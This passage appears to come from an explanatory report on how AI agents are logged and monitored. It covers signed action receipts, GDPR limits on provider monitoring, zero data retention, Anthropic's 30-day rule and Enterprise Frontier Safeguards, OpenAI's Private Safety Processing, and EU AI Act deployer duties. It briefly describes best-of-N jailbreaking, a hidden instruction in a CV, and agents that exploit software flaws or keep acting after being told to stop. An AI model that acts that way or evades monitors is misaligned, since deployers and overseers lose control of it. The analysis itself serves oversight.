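Detailed logs are also a target for thieves, because they can include passwords from a coding agent's commands or a whole CV from a tool's inputs. Such a log would have been very useful to the intruders who stole Salesloft's tokens. Because of this risk, Claude Code and Cowork leave out prompts and tool inputs unless an administrator asks for them, although Cowork always includes the user's email address. The deployer has to choose between a log that is safe to keep and one detailed enough to show what went wrong. The sample trace avoids much of this conflict, because its scope, approval and outcome fields contain neither a CV nor a password.

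### Records signed by the connected service

A connected service could make some of these fields harder to falsify by using a private cryptographic key to sign a short receipt after each action. The receipt would list the account, its permission scope, the action, the outcome and the time. The deployer would pass it to the model provider, which could check the signature against the service's published public key. The check would fail if the deployer had altered the receipt.

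A signed receipt is stronger evidence than a log stored in a form that nobody can edit, which Vaughan recommends for compliance. Uneditable storage prevents someone from altering a record later, but it doesn't show that the record was true when it was written. Chan and colleagues suggest a related use of cryptography, to confirm which agent an identifier belongs to. That would help the database's operator trust the agent, whereas a signed receipt would help the provider trust what the deployer reports about the database.

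A signature proves only that the service issued the receipt. A test database could sign one too, so the service would have to state whether the account was live. Payment companies could do this fairly easily, since they commonly issue separate keys for testing and for real payments. The recruitment firm runs its own applicant database, so it would sign its own receipts, and the provider would still be relying on the firm's word. The method therefore works best for outside services such as banks and email companies.

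The deployer could also withhold receipts that looked bad. If the service numbered its receipts, the provider could tell that receipt 41 was missing from a series of 60, but it still couldn't tell if the agent had a second account. And the service would have to build and maintain all this mainly for the benefit of model providers, which are not its customers.

A deployer can get part of the benefit without signatures by comparing the service's log with its agent's log. Every action the service logged for the agent's account should match a tool call in the agent's log. If an action has no matching call, someone else may be using the agent's credential. The Salesloft thieves' downloads would have stood out because they matched no activity by the chat agent. But Salesloft ran the agent and its customers owned the Salesforce records, so Salesloft and its customers would have had to share logs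 to make the comparison.

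## Privacy limits on provider monitoring, and monitoring without reading content

A model provider could learn more about its customers' agents by storing and reading their traffic, which in the recruitment firm's case would include job applicants' CVs. Data protection law, secrecy rules and contracts limit what a provider may store and who may look at it. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep more of their traffic, and many objected. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems in which software checks a customer's traffic over time without the provider's staff reading it.

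### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The recruitment firm is the controller of its applicants' data. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* describes business customers as the controllers for its commercial services and Anthropic as their processor.

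Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adds in its 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors that a processor may not use the data for its own purposes. If it does, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

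The firm could instruct its provider to check each night's requests for signs of a stolen key. The provider would find it harder to justify reading the CVs in those requests to learn how employers set up their agents, because it would be doing so for its own purposes. It could claim a legitimate interest in safety, but it would have to show that it needs the CVs and that the applicants' interests don't outweigh that interest.

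Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A credential's permission scope and an approval setting contain nothing about any applicant, so a provider that wants only those facts could hardly justify collecting whole conversations. It has a better case for collecting them when it is looking for attacks, because the evidence is often in the text. Article 5 also limits how long a company may keep personal data. If the firm screens sixty applicants a night, a provider that stores everything for 30 days holds about 1,800 CVs at any time. Some will mention an illness or a trade union, and the GDPR gives such details extra protection.

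Article 2 of the EU AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a provider can't treat its duty to assess systemic risks as general permission to read customers' traffic. The Code of Practice likewise refers to methods that protect privacy when it suggests that providers analyse logs.

### Secrecy, banking, health and staff

The law may bar some customers from letting a provider's staff read their data, even if their contract allows it. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and members of some other professions to disclose their clients' secrets. They may share these secrets with outside service providers as far as the service requires, if they bind those providers to secrecy. A lawyer can argue that a model has to process a draft contract to correct it, but it is harder to argue that the correction requires a safety reviewer at the model's provider to read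 the draft.

In the United States, a hospital needs a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data for it. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to specify where the supplier will process and store data. If using a new model means storing data somewhere else, the bank can't simply accept the change.

EU law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sending source code to a provider under a confidentiality agreement does not necessarily forfeit that protection, but every extra copy or reader adds another way for the code to leak.

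Agent transcripts also contain a good deal of information about employees. A coding agent's log shows when a developer started work, what they didn't know and how often they had to correct a mistake. German works councils have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. An employee may care more about who reads the log than about where it is stored. A bank can solve its secrecy problem by having its own security team read the logs, but some employees would rather have their prompts read by a stranger at the provider than by someone who knows their manager.

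### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Many regulated companies have therefore used models under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's basic promise, stated in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is not to keep an eligible API customer's prompts or responses after processing a request.

Zero data retention (ZDR) still allows some monitoring, because the provider analyses prompts and responses before discarding them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. But if the provider later learns of a new kind of attack, it can't check earlier traffic for it.

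The exceptions vary between sellers. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material under US law, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has ZDR. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock stores classifier-flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days unless an eligible customer asks for full ZDR. A company that uses the same model through two sellers may have to check two sets of exceptions.

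### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic required prompts and outputs from both to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under this rule, now includes versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

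The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. It affected organisations with ZDR only if they wanted the new models. They could turn on retention in one workspace (a separate area within an account) and keep ZDR in the others. The recruitment firm could have let its developers use Fable 5 in one workspace while its agent kept processing CVs with an older model in another.

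Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A person who could compare the 300 prompts would recognise the attack almost immediately.

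Weak evidence can also add up. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an account sends a request that attackers are 1.5 times as likely to send as other users. The chance that the account belongs to an attacker rises from 0.01% to 0.015%, which is too low to justify action. After thirty such requests, the chance is about 95%, because 1.5³⁰ is roughly 190,000. This calculation assumes the requests are independent. Requests from one account usually resemble one another, so the real increase would be smaller, but a system that keeps no record of earlier requests can't combine the evidence from them.

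By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the conversation has been part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep it.

The case for retaining data is strongest when an intruder may be using a customer's account. A bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack from its own account, but someone who has stolen its credentials might. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse Anthropic has found involved stolen enterprise credentials. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation from Anthropic's September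 threat report in which an agent targeted about 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A provider could use less personal data by storing a risk score for each request instead of its text. It could still add up the scores to detect known attacks from weak evidence, but it couldn't use old scores to find a technique that the classifier had not learned to recognise. InfoQ reported that Anthropic kept the text partly to catch novel attacks. If text is stored for only 30 days, though, a provider can't compare the text of attack steps taken 31 days apart, because each is deleted before the next arrives.

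### The objections

Bedrock customers had the most to lose because, with earlier Claude models, their prompts and outputs had stayed within AWS, which had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews. In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock had been valuable as a neutral intermediary between companies and model providers. Once Anthropic could read the data, a customer had to amend contracts, update its list of sub-processors (the companies that handle data for its processor) and reconsider its legal basis for each use.

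InfoQ quoted a commenter who had a business associate agreement with AWS for health data but none with Anthropic, and who asked whether Anthropic would offer one. A German practitioner called the retention rule a deal breaker. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and other privacy rules. That overstates the law, since the GDPR does not ban 30 days' retention and much proprietary data isn't personal. But these firms would have had to justify the storage to regulators and clients, and some had probably promised clients that it would never happen.

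Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities require US companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. AWS is a US company, so European Bedrock customers were already exposed to this law, but the new rule added a second US company that could receive a demand. For customers who had used ZDR, the rule also created a month of data to hand over where there had been almost none.

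AWS gave security teams no notice. Anyone with the right key could turn on data sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS logged that command under a different heading from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's monitoring tools could miss it. For a few days in June, a deployer might not have known that its developers had agreed to send their prompts to Anthropic.

The models then became unavailable for reasons unrelated to privacy. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls. Access ended on June 12 and resumed on July 1, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The 30-day rule still applied when the models returned.

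### Whether Bedrock data went to Anthropic

AWS and Anthropic gave customers different answers about where the retained data was. In its launch post, AWS warned that once customers opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In the June version of its documentation, AWS also told customers that it shared their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. But according to Anthropic's help page, the retained data was inside AWS, and Anthropic was still saying this in July. Farris suggested that both answers could be true if the data stayed in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's reviewers read it there, but neither company had confirmed this.

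Later documents narrow down when the arrangement ended. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* describes a test on July 5 in which the sharing setting still unlocked the model. *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that between August 21 and September 2, AWS removed a sentence about transferring content to Anthropic. When Fable 5.1 came to Bedrock, AWS announced that the model required a different setting, under which Amazon staff do any human review.

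| Date in 2026 | Position on Bedrock |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Customers must permit AWS to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use Fable 5 |
| June 12 to 30 | Fable 5 is unavailable |
| July 5 | The sharing setting still unlocks Fable 5 |
| August 21 | AWS's terms still describe a transfer to Anthropic |
| Early September | AWS removes the sentence and introduces review by its own staff |
| December | AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with Anthropic |

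AWS and Anthropic both say on their current pages that retained data stays in AWS. AWS now calls the sharing setting "legacy" and says that choosing it no longer sends anything to the model's provider. AWS's page describes only current practice, so it doesn't show how much data, if any, Anthropic received over the summer. Companies that used Fable 5 on Bedrock before September had to permit the transfer, and AWS had told them to expect one, so Anthropic may have received their prompts.

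AWS also says that customers who choose the current setting are "explicitly instructing" it to keep their data for the review that Anthropic requires. This wording fits Article 28 of the GDPR, which requires an instruction from the controller. Customers who don't choose the setting can't use the model unless they qualify for an exemption. Under the September change, anyone who reads a flagged CV from one of the recruitment firm's applicants works for Amazon.

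### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for checking related requests together while still offering zero data retention. The announcement said some recent models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, plainly a reference to Anthropic. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that risks often emerge over time instead of in a single prompt and response. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack.

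Suppose the recruitment firm were an eligible customer. OpenAI's existing checks would examine each of its agent's requests individually, as they do under ordinary ZDR. The content would stay on infrastructure that the firm controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content on OpenAI's own servers, encrypted with the firm's keys, which OpenAI's staff would not have. In either case, automated systems would then look for patterns across the firm's requests.

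If they found one, the firm would receive a full alert, and OpenAI would receive only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI could use this signal to decide whether to take action, such as suspending an account. Its staff would not see the content, even after a flag. If there were eight types and four levels of severity, a signal would have 32 possible values, far too few to encode a CV. The signal could still be sensitive in context. For example, an informed reader might infer something about a named drug company's plans from a warning about biological research there.

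The firm would investigate with its own records. It could choose to send OpenAI the relevant content to appeal against a decision or explain suspicious-looking activity. This works well for a company whose agent ran an authorised security test, because it can send the contract for the test. But a law firm's only convincing evidence may be a privileged document it isn't allowed to share.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether the paper has appeared. The August announcement doesn't explain how the automated systems get access to content on a customer's servers, how long the customer must keep it, or what happens if the customer deletes it.

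### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. More than 100 customers helped develop it, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models for their own internal business applications. It evidently considered a few months without checks across sessions an acceptable risk for selected customers, although it can withdraw the offer. On Bedrock, the offer runs until December 31, 2026.

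EFS entered public beta on November 24 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). A customer keeps its prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that once the data is there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They also look for agents that act beyond their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

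When the software finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can retrieve the report from the company's storage, fetch it through an API or feed it into its existing monitoring tools. The team has to open the stored conversations itself to find out what happened. No one at Anthropic or the cloud company can review those conversations, and neither company may use them to train models or classifiers.

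Help Net Security points out that customers must now staff the review of alerts themselves. If a bank's agents ran 200,000 sessions a month and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the bank would have 200 false alarms a month to investigate. A large bank has a team for this, but a company with one IT administrator may ignore the alerts, and a real attack would then get no more attention than it would without EFS.

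Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so turning on the first does not turn on the other two. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the monitoring and the data stays within that company's environment. When the beta opened, support for Microsoft's Foundry service was planned but not yet available.

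The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, although CX Today reported in its headline that Anthropic had dropped it. The table compares the three arrangements. The OpenAI column describes the August preview, and the EFS column assumes the customer has turned on every option.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule, direct customers | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
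| Where the content is | Anthropic's storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic; eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer |
| What reads the content | Automated systems, then approved reviewers if flagged | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged conversations | Type and severity of the activity | No content |
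| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer, with enforcement by OpenAI | Customer |
| How to appeal | Not described | Customer can send relevant content | Not described |

An appeal matters less under EFS if only the customer receives the alert, because no one outside has accused the customer of anything. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover what happens if the customer is responsible for the misuse, or if the intruder controls the account that receives the alerts. OpenAI's design handles these cases more clearly, because OpenAI gets its own signal and can act on it. For customers with temporary ZDR, Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. They could stop an openly harmful request, but they are likely to miss a slow attack made up of harmless-looking ones.

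Separate storage may also make it harder to find an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. Anthropic originally argued that monitoring had to connect activity across time and accounts. If someone steals API keys from five companies and sends a fifth of an attack through each, the evidence ends up in five stores, each with its own encryption keys. The monitoring software might compare signals from all five, but neither company says in its announcement whether it can.

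### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A customer that holds the encryption key still lacks complete control over its data, because the monitoring software has to decrypt conversations to analyse them. Whoever controls that software could change it to save a copy or to send a whole conversation instead of a short signal. The customer would still have to trust the provider's promise about its software, even though it no longer has to trust the provider's storage.

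Confidential computing reduces this dependence by running a program in a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

Remote attestation lets a customer check from elsewhere which program is running in the protected area:

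1. The processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the program as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a private key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the decryption key to that program. A program that someone had altered to save copies would have a different hash and would get no key.

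The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it behaves well. Someone the customer trusts has to examine the source code of the approved version and confirm that it produces the same hash. Every update changes the hash, which is awkward for safety software that may need a new rule within hours of a new attack. The customer also has to trust the chip, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas.

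Protecting only the monitor would leave a larger gap, because the model has to process every prompt before the monitor can analyse it. If the model runs on ordinary servers, a dishonest administrator could copy the prompts there. To guarantee privacy completely, the provider would also have to run the model in a protected area.

Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions confidential computing or remote attestation, but OpenAI has been considering them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, presents both as ways to give stronger guarantees than a policy can. Tetali calls the subject an open area of exploration and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The talk does not establish that Private Safety Processing uses either technique.

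Anthropic's documents leave a similar gap. In July, its help page referred readers to a white paper on the threats to retained data and the privacy controls against them. That paper accompanied the 30-day rule and may not describe EFS, which Anthropic announced later. The current help page no longer mentions the paper.

### What the monitoring can find out about an agent's access

Both systems work from prompts and outputs, so they reveal nothing new about the recruitment firm's database credential. They do make it easier to connect separate requests. The software could compare the sixty-one conversations from an overnight screening and detect that the agent had rejected every applicant with a career break. It would have to be set up to look for this pattern, and Anthropic's published examples concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, not discrimination.

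A stored history could also give clues about the agent's permissions. If the database refused a change on Monday and accepted the same kind of change on Thursday, someone probably widened the agent's access. But the monitor relies on what the agent's software reports, so if the firm's test and live deployments sent identical requests, even months of traffic would not help distinguish them.

A monitor can sometimes detect an integration that the agent has never used. If the firm's software lists a payment tool in every request, the monitor can find the tool even though the agent has never called it. If the software loads tools only when the agent needs them, an unused one won't appear. Unused permissions are harder to detect. The firm may have connected its calendar with a token that can also read every employee's email, but as long as the agent only books interviews, nothing in its prompts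 or outputs will reveal the extra access. A thief could use the token without going through the model, as the Salesloft intruders did.

The same limit applies to agents that exceed their authority. The monitor can compare an agent's actions with its instructions. If the firm has told its agent only to rank applicants and the agent tries to reject one, the conflict appears in the text. OpenAI gives the similar example of a system that continues to act after someone has told it to stop. But if a developer has given the agent an administrator's password by mistake, the monitor has nothing to flag as long as the agent follows its instructions, even though the password makes a hidden instruction in a CV more dangerous.

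Greater privacy may also limit what the provider learns about how people use its models. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic holds its direct customers' text for a month and could perhaps study some of it in aggregate, as it did with its API traffic. Under EFS, the text is in the customer's storage and only automated safety systems may read it. Banks, hospitals and law firms have the strongest reasons to choose this arrangement, so the provider could have the least evidence about agents in settings where mistakes are especially serious.

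A provider could learn some of this without reading anyone's conversations. The customer's software could attach the agent's permission scope, approval setting and environment to its requests, and the monitoring system could return totals, such as the number of agents with write access and no human approval. Neither company proposes this in its announcement, and both designs would need a new kind of signal, since an alert about misuse provides little information about an agent that is working normally.

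### What customers and outsiders can check

An EFS customer can see that its conversations are in its own storage, and its cloud company's logs should show when the monitoring system read them and used the key. The customer can also withdraw the key. But it can't confirm from these logs that Anthropic kept no copy when the model processed the request, or that the software used the text only to look for misuse.

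A customer that controls the storage can also delete the evidence, and so can an intruder with an administrator's account. The monitoring system might detect that a file was missing, and the provider could suspend the account until someone explained why. Neither company said in its announcement whether it does this.

A customer could test the monitoring with planted attacks, if the provider agreed. The customer's security team might spread a harmless imitation of a data theft across ten sessions, wait for an alert, and repeat the test with other imitations. A monitor that caught half of such attacks would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing ten in a row, so ten straight misses would be strong evidence of a poor monitor. Catching all ten would be weaker evidence of a good one, because real attackers would try to avoid the patterns the team imitated. Neither announcement includes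 detection or false alarm rates that a customer could compare with its own results.

People outside the arrangement have much less information. An applicant can use the GDPR to ask the recruitment firm what it does with a CV and who receives it, but if asked about copies, the firm could only repeat its provider's assurance. Independent researchers don't have the stored conversations or the monitoring software. Data protection authorities can demand information from both companies and inspect their premises, and the AI Office can ask model providers how their monitoring works. Over the summer, even Bedrock's customers could not tell from two companies' official pages where their data was.

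## Deployer duties under the EU AI Act

A deployer can find out things about its agent that the model provider can't observe. The EU AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to supervise them, keep logs, and report serious incidents to the company that built the system and to national authorities. No deployer duty in the Act requires a company to tell the model's provider which tools or accounts its agent can use.

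### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The postponement covers all the articles discussed below, so the recruitment firm has none of these duties yet.

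The main reasons the amendment gives for the delay are that technical standards were missing and national authorities were not ready. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they meet the matching requirement of the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The recruitment firm could therefore run its original agent, which has read-only access and needs a recruiter's approval, for years without these duties. If it added write access and removed the approval step after the cut-off, it would have to decide whether this was a significant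 design change. The amendment's explanation of the exemption does not mention changes to permissions or settings.

### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. These duties are easiest to follow if the recruitment firm buys its agent from a software vendor instead of building it, because the vendor is then the system provider and the firm is only the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that includes the July changes, gives the current wording.

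**Instructions for use.** The firm must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to the vendor's instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, any changes the vendor has planned, and the measures for human oversight. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, the firm breaches Article 26 by switching off that approval.

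**Human oversight.** The firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A temp who approves sixty drafts an hour and has no power to stop the agent would not meet this test. Under Article 14, the system's design must let overseers understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

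**Input data.** The firm must make sure that the data the agent works from is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. The firm controls the job requirements and any filter it applies to CVs before the agent receives them. The Act's definition of input data also includes material that a system acquires by itself, such as a web page about an applicant, but the firm doesn't control the page's content.

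**Monitoring and reporting.** The firm must monitor the agent based on the instructions and, where relevant, give the vendor information for its post-market monitoring. If the firm has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the vendor or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the vendor, the reporting rules for system providers apply to the firm.

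The duty to warn of a risk covers only risks from use "in accordance with the instructions". Suppose the firm switched off approval against the instructions and then noticed that the agent was rejecting people with career breaks. Read literally, the duty would not require the firm to tell the vendor, although the firm would still have to restore approval. The duty to report serious incidents has no such limit, so the firm would have to tell the vendor if the rejections broke discrimination law. A regulator might well read the warning duty more broadly, but a firm that has ignored the instructions has a reason to prefer the literal reading.

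An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The warehouse applicant would therefore learn that the firm uses AI. Article 26 does not require the firm to say whether a recruiter looked at the application or what else the agent can do with it.

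### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification (discussed below), and must support monitoring by the system's provider and deployer. A change in what the agent's credential allows, or in the approval rule, would seem to be such an event.

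The Act sets minimum log contents, including the time of each use and the people who checked the result, only for remote biometric identification systems. It names no fields for recruitment systems, so a firm could record each tool call and its time, leave out the permission scope, and argue that its logs were adequate. Nannini and colleagues list draft European standards on logging that may settle the details, but these were still in development in October.

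Article 19 requires the system provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty for logs under its control. Data protection law can change the period. The vendor will probably control most of the logs if it hosts the recruitment agent, and the firm will if the agent runs on the firm's own servers. At sixty applications a night, six months of logs cover about 11,000 applications.

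A company that only supplies the model through an API is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system, so these articles don't require it to keep anything. The firm can use a model under zero data retention and still meet its duty by keeping its own records. This suits customers worried about confidentiality, but it means the six-month rule gives the model provider no additional information.

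National authorities can ask a system provider for the logs it controls, and deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. Article 26 does not place a general duty on deployers to send logs to the provider. A provider that wants those logs for its own monitoring would have to ask for them or build the product to send them automatically.

### The fundamental-rights assessment

Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but it excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. A private warehouse company that used an agent to hire drivers wouldn't need to do this assessment, but a city council that used the same agent would.

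The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks to them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

This would show clearly how a council's agent fits into its hiring, but not necessarily what the agent's credentials allow, because the list does not include connected systems or permissions. A careful council would mention them when describing the process and the risks, but a council could complete every item with only a general description of the software.

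The council would send its results to the national market surveillance authority on a questionnaire that the AI Office has to design. If the council later stopped requiring a recruiter's approval, it would have to update the description of human oversight. Article 27 doesn't specify whether the council must also send the authority the update, and it doesn't require the council to send any version to the vendor or the model provider. The July amendment saves deployers work by letting them refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the material, but a reader may then need both documents to understand an agent.

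### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the much heavier duties of a system provider. Under Article 25, this happens if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

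A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before launch) and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the vendor assessed the recruitment agent both with and without write access, the firm can therefore turn write access on and remain a deployer. The firm may become the provider if it gives the agent a more powerful database account when the vendor assessed only a read-only version.

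While the firm is a deployer, it must inform the vendor of serious incidents. Once the firm becomes the provider, the vendor no longer counts as the provider of that system, and the firm answers for it directly to the authority. The vendor may therefore lose its right to hear about serious incidents involving the agents that customers have changed most. Article 25 doesn't require the firm to announce its new role, though the vendor will probably find out if the firm asks for help.

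Article 25(2) requires the first provider to cooperate closely with the firm, as the new provider, and to supply the information, technical access and assistance it needs. The July amendment made this duty more specific by adding technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Article 25 also protects the first provider's trade secrets, so the two could still dispute how much the firm may see.

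Under the amended text, the first provider does not have to cooperate or hand over documentation if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored this restriction would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

The exception is awkwardly drafted because it makes the whole paragraph inapplicable, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. On a literal reading, a vendor that prohibited recruitment uses could remain the provider of a recruitment system that a customer created anyway. That seems unlikely to be the intention, because the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that could clarify this. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank,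 reports that the AI Office is also working on guidelines for substantial modifications.

### Agreements with suppliers

When the recruitment firm builds its own agent, it relies on Article 25(4), because Article 25(2) applies only when a firm takes over someone else's system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies something used in it to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the system provider will get. The July amendment added AI models to the list of supplies, so the rule now clearly covers the company that trained the model.

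The paragraph also covers suppliers of tools and services. For example, the firm would need an agreement with its calendar supplier, and could use that agreement to require notice before the supplier adds a new tool for cancelling interviews. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their weights under an open licence. It's hard to see how such a developer could make an individual agreement with a firm that downloaded its model without telling it.

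Like the documentation duty in Article 53, the duty in Article 25(4) is owed to the system provider. It is meant to enable the recruitment firm to comply with the Act. The firm and the model provider may add a clause under which the firm reports its agent's tools and permissions, but Article 25(4) doesn't require one.

### General-purpose assistants and disclaimers

An employer might also screen applicants with a general office assistant that no one designed for recruitment. The assistant's "intended purpose" then largely determines who is the provider of the high-risk system. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a general-purpose system decides what it is for, so the user may take on the provider's duties. But the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

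The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, put more responsibility on system providers. Under this interpretation, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use the disclaimer excludes.

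Suppose a vendor advertises an assistant for "every task in your office" and shows it shortlisting CVs, while its terms prohibit hiring decisions. Under the draft, the assistant would be a high-risk system and the vendor would be its provider. An employer that used it for recruitment would be a deployer and would have to report serious incidents to the vendor. If the vendor instead clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, an employer that used the assistant to rank applicants would change the assistant's purpose and become its provider. The vendor could then refuse to cooperate.

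This matters for model providers because several sell general assistants under their own names. A model provider whose assistant counted as a high-risk recruitment system would have to monitor it after release and would receive employers' incident reports. The provider can avoid both by consistently excluding recruitment from the assistant's intended uses, and the cost of compliance gives it a reason to do so. It could then no longer advertise the assistant to recruiters or publish sample prompts for sorting CVs. Some employers would probably still use the assistant for recruitment, and they would have no reason under the Act to tell the provider.

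The draft's rule concerns AI systems, so a model offered through an API doesn't become a high-risk system merely because a customer could build one with it. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

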